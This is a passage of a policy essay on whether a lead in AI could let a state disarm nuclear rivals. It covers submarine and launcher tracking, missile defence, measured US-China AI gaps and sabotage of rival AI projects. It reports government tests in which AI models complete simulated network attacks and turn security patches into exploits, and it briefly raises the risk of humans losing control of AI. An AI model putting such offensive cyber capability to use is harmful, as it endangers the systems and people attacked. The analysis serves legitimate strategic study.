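Searching for a moving target also involves an element of chance that better computers can't remove. Suppose a searcher needs time *T* to sweep an area once. With a perfect sensor, one sweep would find any submarine that stayed still. A moving submarine may slip into water the searcher has already covered, so the chance of finding it by time *t* is roughly

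1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

This reaches 95 per cent after three times the length of a single sweep and 99 per cent after about 4.6 times, but never reaches 100. AI could shorten *T* by making sensors more sensitive, but a sensor that can detect a very quiet submarine will also produce many false alarms. Stefanick notes that once these are dense enough, tracking software can lose the real target even with unlimited computing power.

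The defender can also search for the submarines that are hunting its own. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, where they can lay sensors on the seabed and patrol from the air. If these sensors would detect an intruding American submarine at twice the rate at which it would find its target, they would detect it first two times out of three. At ten times the rate, they would detect it first 91 per cent of the time. The defender can also use decoys as simple as a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. Stefanick expects such protection to improve faster than the threat and thinks missile submarines will remain reliable for at least twenty years.

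Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) are less confident, warning in *Transparent Oceans?* that keeping these submarines hidden may become an "insuperable" task. Cote (2019) argues that how well submarines can hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. American submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, while Russian and Chinese ones leave ports close to American allies. An American government auditor once judged submerged American missile submarines even harder to detect than people generally thought, and Korda (2020) considered that still true. Any breakthrough in detection would therefore probably threaten Russia and China before the United States.

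### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which they hide under bridges and in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to finding these trucks. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and photographs of Chinese launchers on parade could help train a system to recognise them.

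An attacker that does not know exactly where a mobile launcher is could bombard the whole area it might be in with nuclear warheads. If the launcher's truck can travel at speed *v* and was last seen *t* hours ago, it could be anywhere in an area of up to π(*vt*)². At 40 kilometres an hour, that area is about 1,260 square kilometres after half an hour and 35 square kilometres after five minutes. AI that cut the time since the last sighting from thirty minutes to five would therefore shrink the target area by a factor of 36.

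Driving faster is a good defence because, by the same formula, doubling the speed quadruples the area. States can also hang nets over roads or build dummy launchers, without matching the attacker's AI. Li concluded in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* that relatively simple countermeasures put in doubt whether a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles continuously. But given the size of the American arsenal, he did not think the missiles were sure to survive, and he wrote that neither country could be completely confident.

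AI can also help the defender hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives examples such as underwater drones that imitate missile submarines and fake images inserted into satellite feeds.

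Pimpale's answer is a surprise attack in peacetime, when the trucks are in their garrisons, the bombers on their airfields and most submarines in port. The attacker would then have to find only a few submarines at sea.

### Disrupting command and control

A surprise attack would still fail if the rival launched its missiles before the attacker's arrived. Pimpale thinks missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the warning and order a response. Cyber attacks could slow that response further. He doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can find software flaws an attacker could use to confuse or slow the system.

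Winter-Levy also considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command and control, and the hardest to assess. He thinks it might disable early warning or disrupt orders, and that even delaying a response could give the attacker time to find submarines and trucks. But the American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons are not connected to a network. An attacker would probably also need to stay inside the rival's systems for a long time, and if the rival discovered the intrusion, it could mistake it for the start of a war.

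The easiest countermeasure is to give orders in advance. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system designed to pass launch authority to lower levels if an attack cuts off the leadership. Goldstein and Salib suggest that other states might let more people order a launch, or build systems that fire unless someone regularly cancels the order. Either would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

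### Intercepting surviving missiles

If a first strike had destroyed most of the arsenal, missile defence would only have to stop the missiles that survived. But the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the Americans fired four at each warhead, they would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping it (1 − 0.45⁴), assuming the shots were independent. They would have enough interceptors for eleven warheads, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all eleven, and decoys would make those odds much worse.

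AI might get better at telling warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn from the rival's missile tests, and the rival could make those tests misleading.

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile just after launch, before it released its decoys. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 of them, but because they would be circling the earth, only a small share could reach any one launch site in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay with a position between Pimpale's and Winter-Levy's, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. If the requirement grows in proportion, 100,000 could stop about 62 such missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough for Pimpale's plan, which is to use the interceptors against the missiles that survive a successful first strike. Stopping missiles with faster-burning engines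 would take many more interceptors.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that a constellation of space-based interceptors would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of them, depending on the threat, and would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its owner would then have to keep replacing interceptors as they fell out of orbit. They think Russia and China could easily acquire highly effective countermeasures.

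A rival could also bypass these defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and smuggled bombs would not have to pass any interceptors. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile (2026)* notes that Russian cruise missiles can already approach from unexpected directions and fly close to the ground. It also reports that experts do not expect an imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, despite recent damage to its forces and growing American defences. Goldstein and Salib describe a more desperate option, in which a weak state threatens to ruin the climate by detonating a hidden stockpile in place. No interceptor could stop that, but the state would have to persuade others that it was willing to destroy itself.

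### Whether AI could make the attack cheaper than the defence

Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike has always been too expensive and that a rival could usually restore its deterrent for less than the attacker had spent. He expects AI to reverse this by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork for new weapons. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so building more missiles is the better investment. If the state leading in AI could make interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defence would become the better investment.

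But the interceptor in this example becomes a hundred times cheaper, while the article forecasts only a tenfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching their products. If AI eliminated the cost of research, development and administration, the products would be only two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching them by about 68 to 80 per cent.

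Pimpale thinks AI could make much of that cut, because part of manufacturing is desk work done by engineers. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for more than $100,000 even though its parts cost only a few thousand. He says his forecast does not depend on progress in robotics, but people would still have to weld, assemble and launch the interceptors.

His comparison also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. That is more plausible for Russia, which has almost no AI industry, than for China. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore argues that the United States would probably fail to disarm China, because China would use its own AI to protect its arsenal. It also argues that Russia could hold out for a while but would eventually become obsolete without AI, and that the smaller nuclear states would be much easier to disarm.

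Winter-Levy agrees that speed matters, because deterrence could fail if the leader turned progress in AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals could adapt. He thinks this is most dangerous when rivals can't see the progress. Other states would see the United States launching 100,000 interceptors and have time to respond, but they might not notice that its computers had become much better at analysing pictures it already collected. Pimpale thinks a state with a large enough lead could become able to disarm a rival in two to five years. Generous and colleagues worry that a deterrent that takes a decade to modify might not keep pace with a rival that used AI to speed up its research. A threatened state could still put up nets, build decoys and send more submarines to sea while it waited for better weapons.

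### What a nearly perfect strike would leave

Suppose a rival has 1,550 nuclear warheads and an attack destroys 95 per cent of them, leaving about 78. If missile defences stopped 90 per cent of those, about eight would reach their targets. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. The same attack would leave 30 of them, and three would get through the same defences.

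The surviving warheads would probably be concentrated in a few places. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200, so missing one submarine might leave the rival with far more than 78 warheads.

Nuclear experts disagree about whether such a strike would count as a success. Most academics in the field think that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal could do unacceptable damage, so it hardly matters exactly how many weapons survive. American policy has long been based on the assumption that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two, which makes it worthwhile to destroy as many weapons as possible. Winter-Levy considers how much damage is acceptable to be a political question rather than a technical one.

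Finding one submarine is also much easier than finding all of them. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each, independently of the others, the attacker's chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding them all, it would need a 99.5 per cent chance of finding each one.

This calculation would be wrong if the attacker relied on a single breakthrough, because the chances of finding each submarine would no longer be independent. Suppose a new sensor has a 95 per cent chance of working, and reveals every submarine if it works and none if it doesn't. The chance of finding any given submarine is still 95 per cent, but the chance of finding all ten rises from 60 to 95 per cent.

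| How the attacker finds ten submarines | Chance of finding all ten | Average number missed | Chance of missing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 95% each | 60% | 0.5 | Almost nil |
| One sensor that reveals all or none | 95% | 0.5 | 5% |

Soviet submarines may have had a similar problem during the Cold War. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the American Pacific Fleet, as saying of the Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." The same weaknesses exposed many submarines at once, so having many of them protected the Soviet Union less than it would have if each submarine's chance of being detected had been independent of the others'.

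But an attacker that relies on one breakthrough can also fail completely. If the rival learned how the sensor worked and found a way to fool it, all ten submarines might survive. The attacker would miss half a submarine on average either way, but if the sensor found either every submarine or none, the attacker would have a one-in-twenty chance of facing the entire fleet.

### Whether anyone would trust the strike

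An attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike or any other surprise attack, and even testing its malware on the rival's nuclear networks would risk discovery. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with a stated confidence of 100 percent. The AI would have to be right about every decoy as well as every weapon. Horowitz (2026) uses the term "trust gaps" for periods when a technology has improved but people still trust it less than it deserves. A strike might therefore be possible before any leader was willing to order it. A leader who trusted the AI too much might also order a strike that could not work.

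*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* gives a formula for how much an attacker would have to gain from a successful strike to justify the risk:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the harm if it fails and I is the expense of attempting it. Suppose D is 100 and ignore I. With a 60 per cent chance of success, the gain from success would have to be worth at least 67. With a 99 per cent chance, a gain of about 1 would be enough. Suppose the AI estimates a 99 per cent chance, but the president thinks there is a one-in-five chance that decoys have fooled it and that the strike would then fail. The overall chance of success falls to 0.8 × 0.99, or 79 per cent, and the required gain rises to about 26.

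The paper argues that this kind of deterrence does not apply to a race for AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not launch a second strike. But this argument assumes that AI can defeat a hidden nuclear arsenal, which is the point in dispute.

Moral scruples might also keep a leader from attacking. Pimpale thinks they would be a weaker restraint if more accurate missiles allowed much smaller warheads, which could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. The surveys about Syria and Iran suggest that the American public might accept such an attack if it seemed likely to work. But according to Pimpale, many Americans believed in the 1980s that the United States was close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, and the United States did not attack.

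### Whether a rival's doubts could be enough

A leading state that doubted it could disarm a rival might still intimidate others with the threat. Pimpale suggests that a state could build its capability openly, so that a rival with no hope of surviving a nuclear war would give in without one. A rival might give in to small demands even if it was unsure the leader could disarm it. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that the leader can disarm it, and a 20 per cent chance that a leader with that ability would use it in this dispute. The chance of a disarming attack is then 6 per cent. If the rival values what it would lose in such an attack at 100, its expected loss is 6. Provided it trusts the leader to demand nothing more, it should concede something worth 5 but not its independence, worth 80.

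The nearest historical test is the Soviet threats to China in 1969, which frightened Chinese leaders into accepting talks but not into compromising.

The leading state could frighten the rival more by announcing where one of its submarines was, but, as with a cyber attack, doing so would prompt the rival to look for the weakness. Even an ultimatum would make a strike harder, because the attack that Pimpale considers most feasible depends on catching trucks in their garrisons and submarines in port, and the rival would send them out once it was warned. The strike most likely to work is therefore brute force without warning, which can't be used for coercion because it has to be kept secret.

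The rival's doubts could also make it more dangerous. A threatened government might sabotage or attack the leader's AI projects, or authorize more officers to launch nuclear weapons. But the Modern War Institute essay points out that doubt can also restrain an attacker, since a government unsure of the nuclear balance has less reason to strike first.

Even if deterrence holds, a lead in AI would matter in disputes that are not worth a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib expect the leader to win more proxy wars. If the United States lost the AI race, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but its nuclear weapons could still deter an invasion.

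If deterrence failed, the leader would have a nuclear monopoly over the states it had disarmed, but it would still have to make them obey. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over the Taliban, who had no nuclear weapons, but was defeated after two decades of trying to impose its political preferences on Afghanistan.

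## How long a lead in AI would last

Pimpale thinks a state far enough ahead in AI might need two to five years to become able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The American nuclear monopoly lasted a little over four years, but most of the AI leads that researchers measured in 2026 were shorter than a year. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that states could enter a dangerous race towards AGI because they expect the first to reach it to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage.

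### The measured gaps

The most direct measure of a lead between states is an index of general AI capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. Epoch AI reports that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Another estimate, published by Epoch AI in May 2026, compares open models with closed ones. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run it. From January to late May, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but the estimate does not compare countries, because Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and OpenAI has released some open ones.

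The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for errors in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from resampled results and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average gap in points was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

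The true gap may be larger, because companies do not always release their strongest models and open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into one of nearly eight months.

News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. The Next Web (2026) reported 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". Stanford's figure compares an American model's score of 1,503 with a Chinese model's 1,464 on Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. If these scores work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model about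 56 per cent of the time. Nobody can tell from these scores how many months the Chinese company would need to catch up.

A lead on an index may also overstate what the leader can do in practice. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met its standard for an employee.

### Cyber capability in 2026

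A short lead matters most in cyber attacks, because they need no new factories. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on brief hacking tasks and on simulated networks, which a model must attack from first entry to final goal. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the simulated attacks. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, was the second. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI thought GPT-5.5's result suggested that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

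One American company's lead over another on a particular test can evidently last only weeks. But this is weak evidence about leads between states, because Anthropic and OpenAI recruit from the same pool of researchers and can buy the same chips. Two models can complete the same attack and still differ in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* calls Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of software flaws. An unofficial summary of that analysis on jc-aiwiki puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so the tests don't show that either model could disable the networks of a state that was fighting back.

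AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is more useful for judging leads between states, because it compares two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with American ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models four months older, and V4-Pro matched one five months older. AISI also gave them a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older.

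AISI therefore estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. V4-Pro was probably further behind on long attacks, since it did worse than a model seven months older that was not among the best. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made.

Chinese models still trailed American ones in government tests, though some people thought the Chinese had already caught up. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported the excitement over GLM-5.2, which seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at long tasks. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, found GLM-5.2 less capable than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, which beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according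 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on a separate index of cyber capability.

| Measured by | Comparison | Capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Closed and open models | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
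| AISI, July 2026 | Closed models and two Chinese open ones | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Closed models and GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still estimated that China was some months away from producing a model as good as Mythos. If so, the American lead in this capability had already lasted more than half a year.

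A six-month lead in AI would not make the leader's own computers safe. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A state six months behind could therefore answer a cyber attack with one of its own.

### What shortens a lead

A follower has an easier task than the leader because it already knows what is possible and can learn from any research the leader publishes. It may also make discoveries of its own. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

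A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. To collect those answers, it opens many accounts with the leading company and asks a very large number of questions. CNAS (2026) cites an April 2026 White House memorandum which found that foreign organisations, mainly in China, were doing this on an industrial scale.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps. It calculated that the United States' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power for training should give it a lead of about 13 months (reported in Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). The actual lead was about six and a half months, and IFP attributed the difference to distillation. That probably overstates the effect of distillation, because published research and Chinese ingenuity would also shorten the lead.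 Brookings thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

Followers can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. The company, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), said that it used the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the training done after the first and broadest stage.

A state that stole the leader's weights would close the gap at once, since it could run the same model. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that if a follower can keep stealing weights while AI is improving very quickly, no large lead may ever develop. But the paper also raises the possibility that the thief might still fall behind for lack of chips. With a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. Soviet spies could likewise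 steal the design of a bomb but not the plutonium for it.

### What lengthens a lead

Computing power is the leader's most durable advantage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

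Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that China's other strengths can make up for its shortage of chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra electricity can't replace missing chips. AI researchers of Chinese origin also haven't been leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Qian also cites an estimate that post-training would take 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024. The chip shortage therefore increasingly affects post-training, where Z.ai made its recent gains.

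Governments can try to widen the gap. IFP recommends action against distillation and tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Anthropic argues that such measures might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so its estimate needs checking against others.

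By IFP's calculation, the existing 16-fold advantage in computing power over China would give a lead of 13 months without distillation, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount of time, each adds about 3¼ months. At that rate, a 24-month lead would require roughly 170 times as much computing power as China has, or some advantage besides computing power.

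AI that speeds up AI research might give the leader a lasting advantage, though Anthropic had not measured a sustained doubling of its own pace by September 2026. Delaney thinks a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates the research. But the follower's research may speed up too. CNAS notes that MiniMax already claims one of its models helped with its own training.

A company can also protect its lead by keeping its best model private so that followers can't copy its answers. But it then gives up revenue from customers that it could spend on more chips.

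### From a lead to a usable threat

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. They were thinking about how much American companies could slow down and still keep a large enough lead. The lead a state would need to coerce others depends on what it has to make while it is ahead.

Suppose AI lets the leader do military research at ten times the normal speed, and a rival gets equally good AI four months later. In those four months the leader can do 40 months of ordinary research, while the rival does four. The leader might finish a design that would otherwise have taken more than three years, but its factories still run at ordinary speed. By the time the rival's research is as fast, a plant that makes 1,000 drones a month will have made only 4,000, and a new plant that takes 18 months to build will be less than a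 quarter complete.

The rival will also need time to build something, which gives the leader a little longer. The leader can coerce the rival with a new weapon only if

L + R > B + T

Here L is the length of the lead in AI, and R is the time the rival needs to deploy a response after its AI catches up. B is the time the leader needs to build, test and deploy the weapon, and T is the time it needs to make a threat and get its way. If the rival can respond as soon as its AI catches up, R is zero and L must be greater than B and T combined.

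The table applies this condition to three weapons, using invented times in months.

| Weapon | B | T | R | Time to spare with a 4-month lead | Time to spare with a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| Armed drones | 18 | 1 | 12 | −3 | 17 |
| Interceptors in orbit | 60 | 1 | 24 | −33 | −13 |

With a lead like those of 2026, only the cyber attack would be ready in time, and Fearon expects the damage from such attacks to be temporary. A two-year lead would also be enough for the drones, which might be able to hold territory. Neither lead would be enough for the interceptors. The leader could have even less time than the table suggests, because a rival can bury cables or build decoys without waiting for better AI. The rival may also adopt AI faster than the leader. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies were focusing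 more on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than on reaching AGI.

In an essay on Kritik Bakis, Sullivan and Feldman describe a "fleeting unipolar window" in which the United States reaches superintelligence first but others can follow quickly. They suggest that the United States could use the time to strengthen its own and its allies' defences, or try to block others from catching up. Successful blocking would increase L and might give the leader enough time for the slower weapons too.

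The United States spent about 41 months of its nuclear monopoly building enough bombs for the 15 priority Soviet cities. If the Soviet Union had been only seven months behind, the monopoly would have ended in February 1946, when the Americans had fewer than ten bombs.

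## How rival states would respond to a lead in AI

Stalin could do little to stop the United States from building more atomic bombs, because he had no way to attack the factories that made them. A state that falls behind in AI is in a stronger position. China could attack American data centres with missiles, and perhaps with cyber attacks, before the United States turned a lead into a usable weapon. The state that is behind may also have a motive for preventive war, because it may fear that the leader's advantage will become permanent. In the 1940s, by contrast, the Americans who wanted a preventive war feared that their own country would lose its lead.

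### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose the United States is about to build AI that it could use to overthrow any other government, and sincerely promises not to. China has to decide whether to believe this promise before the AI is built, because afterward China could no longer punish the United States for breaking it. A later president also may not feel bound by the promise.

The leading state and its rival might both prefer a deal in which the leader keeps its AI and leaves the rival alone, but nobody could enforce the deal after the balance of power had shifted. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell showed that such a shift in power can lead to war even when each side knows exactly what the other wants and can do.

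In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call it "trampling" when a country uses an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily make trampling possible, but point out that a government that fears being trampled might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

A rival that acts now expects to do better than one that waits if

s × p × t × D > K

A rival state deciding whether to sabotage the leader's AI programme can weigh the loss it would expect to prevent against the harm it expects from acting, including retaliation. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage and a 30 per cent chance that it would then use it against the rival, which would lose 100 units as a result. The expected loss from waiting is 12 units. Sabotage with a one-in-five chance of stopping the leader would reduce that loss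 by 2.4, so it is worth trying if the expected harm from acting is less than 2.4. A promise of restraint from the leader can reduce only the chance that it would use its advantage against the rival.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state would not make an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage so easy that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

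A rival state would begin by spying on the leading state's AI project. It could then use hackers or insiders to covertly sabotage a training run, so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. If that failed, it could openly attack the power stations and cooling systems that data centres need, then strike the data centres themselves with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

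Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that rivals have a reason to act whatever the leader intends. A superintelligence would endanger the rivals' survival if the leader kept control of it, and might endanger everyone's if the leader lost control. China might therefore want to stop an American project even if it trusted the American government completely.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a weakness, because a state whose AI project is sabotaged loses only the project, not its cities, as it would after a failed nuclear first strike. Suppose dominance would be worth 1,000 to the leader and a ruined project would mean a loss of 100. The leader would gain on average by trying if it had more than about a 9 per cent chance of finishing before its rivals stopped it. If rivals could raise the loss to 1,000 by also attacking other targets, the leader would need more than a 50 per cent chance.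 But that larger threat is harder to believe, because carrying it out would probably mean a major war.

MAIM also has to compel as well as deter, because companies in both countries are already building ever more capable AI, and a rival would want them to stop short of superintelligence.

### Seeing the threshold coming

A rival can sabotage a bid for dominance only if it recognises the bid. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research institute, doubts that it could in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so there would be no obvious moment to attack. Each side would study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, and he fears that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

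Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real breakthroughs were rare. Suppose that in any month there is a 1 per cent chance that the leader is close to a decisive advantage. Suppose also that the rival's analysts raise the alarm in 80 per cent of the months when the leader is close and in 5 per cent of the months when it is not. Only about 14 per cent of their alarms would be genuine.

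An uncertain intelligence estimate would be a poor basis for a missile attack, but perhaps enough for quiet interference with a training run, which does less harm if the analysts are wrong. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore looks more workable for milder forms of attack. But hidden sabotage, like a hidden cyber attack, is a poor way to coerce, since a company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers.

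### Being able to sabotage

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had argued earlier that the rival's threat to attack was not credible. They thought neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The leader might also reach superintelligence before an attack and use it to prevent one.

The leading state could build its data centres underground to protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would take years longer and be far more expensive than building on the surface, and that insiders and hackers could still get at the machines. A rival could also attack during construction. These objections are strong for a single enormous data centre, but weaker for a project that can spread its work over many ordinary ones.

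Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation. MAIM would instead base peace on the ability to strike first, which works only if each state leaves its AI vulnerable to attack. No government is likely to accept that vulnerability if it can avoid it.

### Controlling escalation

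A state that strikes a data centre wants its opponent to understand that it is attacking an AI project and not starting a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states say in advance which steps they would take, and build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

These measures would help only if both sides agreed about who was attacking whom and why. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to expect confusion. Nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger. Cyber attacks may also have weakened one side without its knowledge. Both could then enter a war thinking they had a good chance of winning.

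Rendall and colleagues also worry that racing would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Like Goldstein and Salib, they think a weaker state might automate its nuclear launches. Several governments have promised not to do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise.

### Whether nuclear states would go to war over AI

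Rendall and colleagues describe three risks in their October 2026 paper. The first is that the United States might lose the race it started, the second is war, and the third is that people might lose control of the AI altogether, in which case no state would win.

They offer three reasons to doubt that a rival would go to war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying another country's AI programme may not be feasible. And the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless.

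But they make an exception if it became clear that the leader's AI was undergoing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster. A rival might then risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, to avoid being at the leader's mercy. Other researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a RAND study by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

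The condition for acting shows how both the doubts and the exception could be right. Suppose cyber sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the leader and an expected harm of 2, while missile strikes have a 70 per cent chance and an expected harm of 30. The figures below are invented, and D is 100 throughout.

| Situation | Chance of a decisive advantage (p) | Chance the leader would trample (t) | Net gain from sabotage | Net gain from strikes |
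|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of a breakthrough | 10% | 30% | −1.4 | −27.9 |
| Leader pulling ahead | 40% | 30% | +0.4 | −21.6 |
| Visible explosion, leader fairly trusted | 90% | 30% | +3.4 | −11.1 |
| Visible explosion, leader distrusted | 90% | 80% | +12.4 | +20.4 |

On these figures, a rival does nothing at first, turns to sabotage as the leader pulls ahead, and chooses missiles only when it sees an intelligence explosion and distrusts the leader. Mazarr would object that the scenarios in the last two rows are unlikely, because he expects gradual progress. Yet he accepts that governments act on what they believe, and that a single profound threshold could change their behaviour.

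War could also begin in Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

### Whether there is a race

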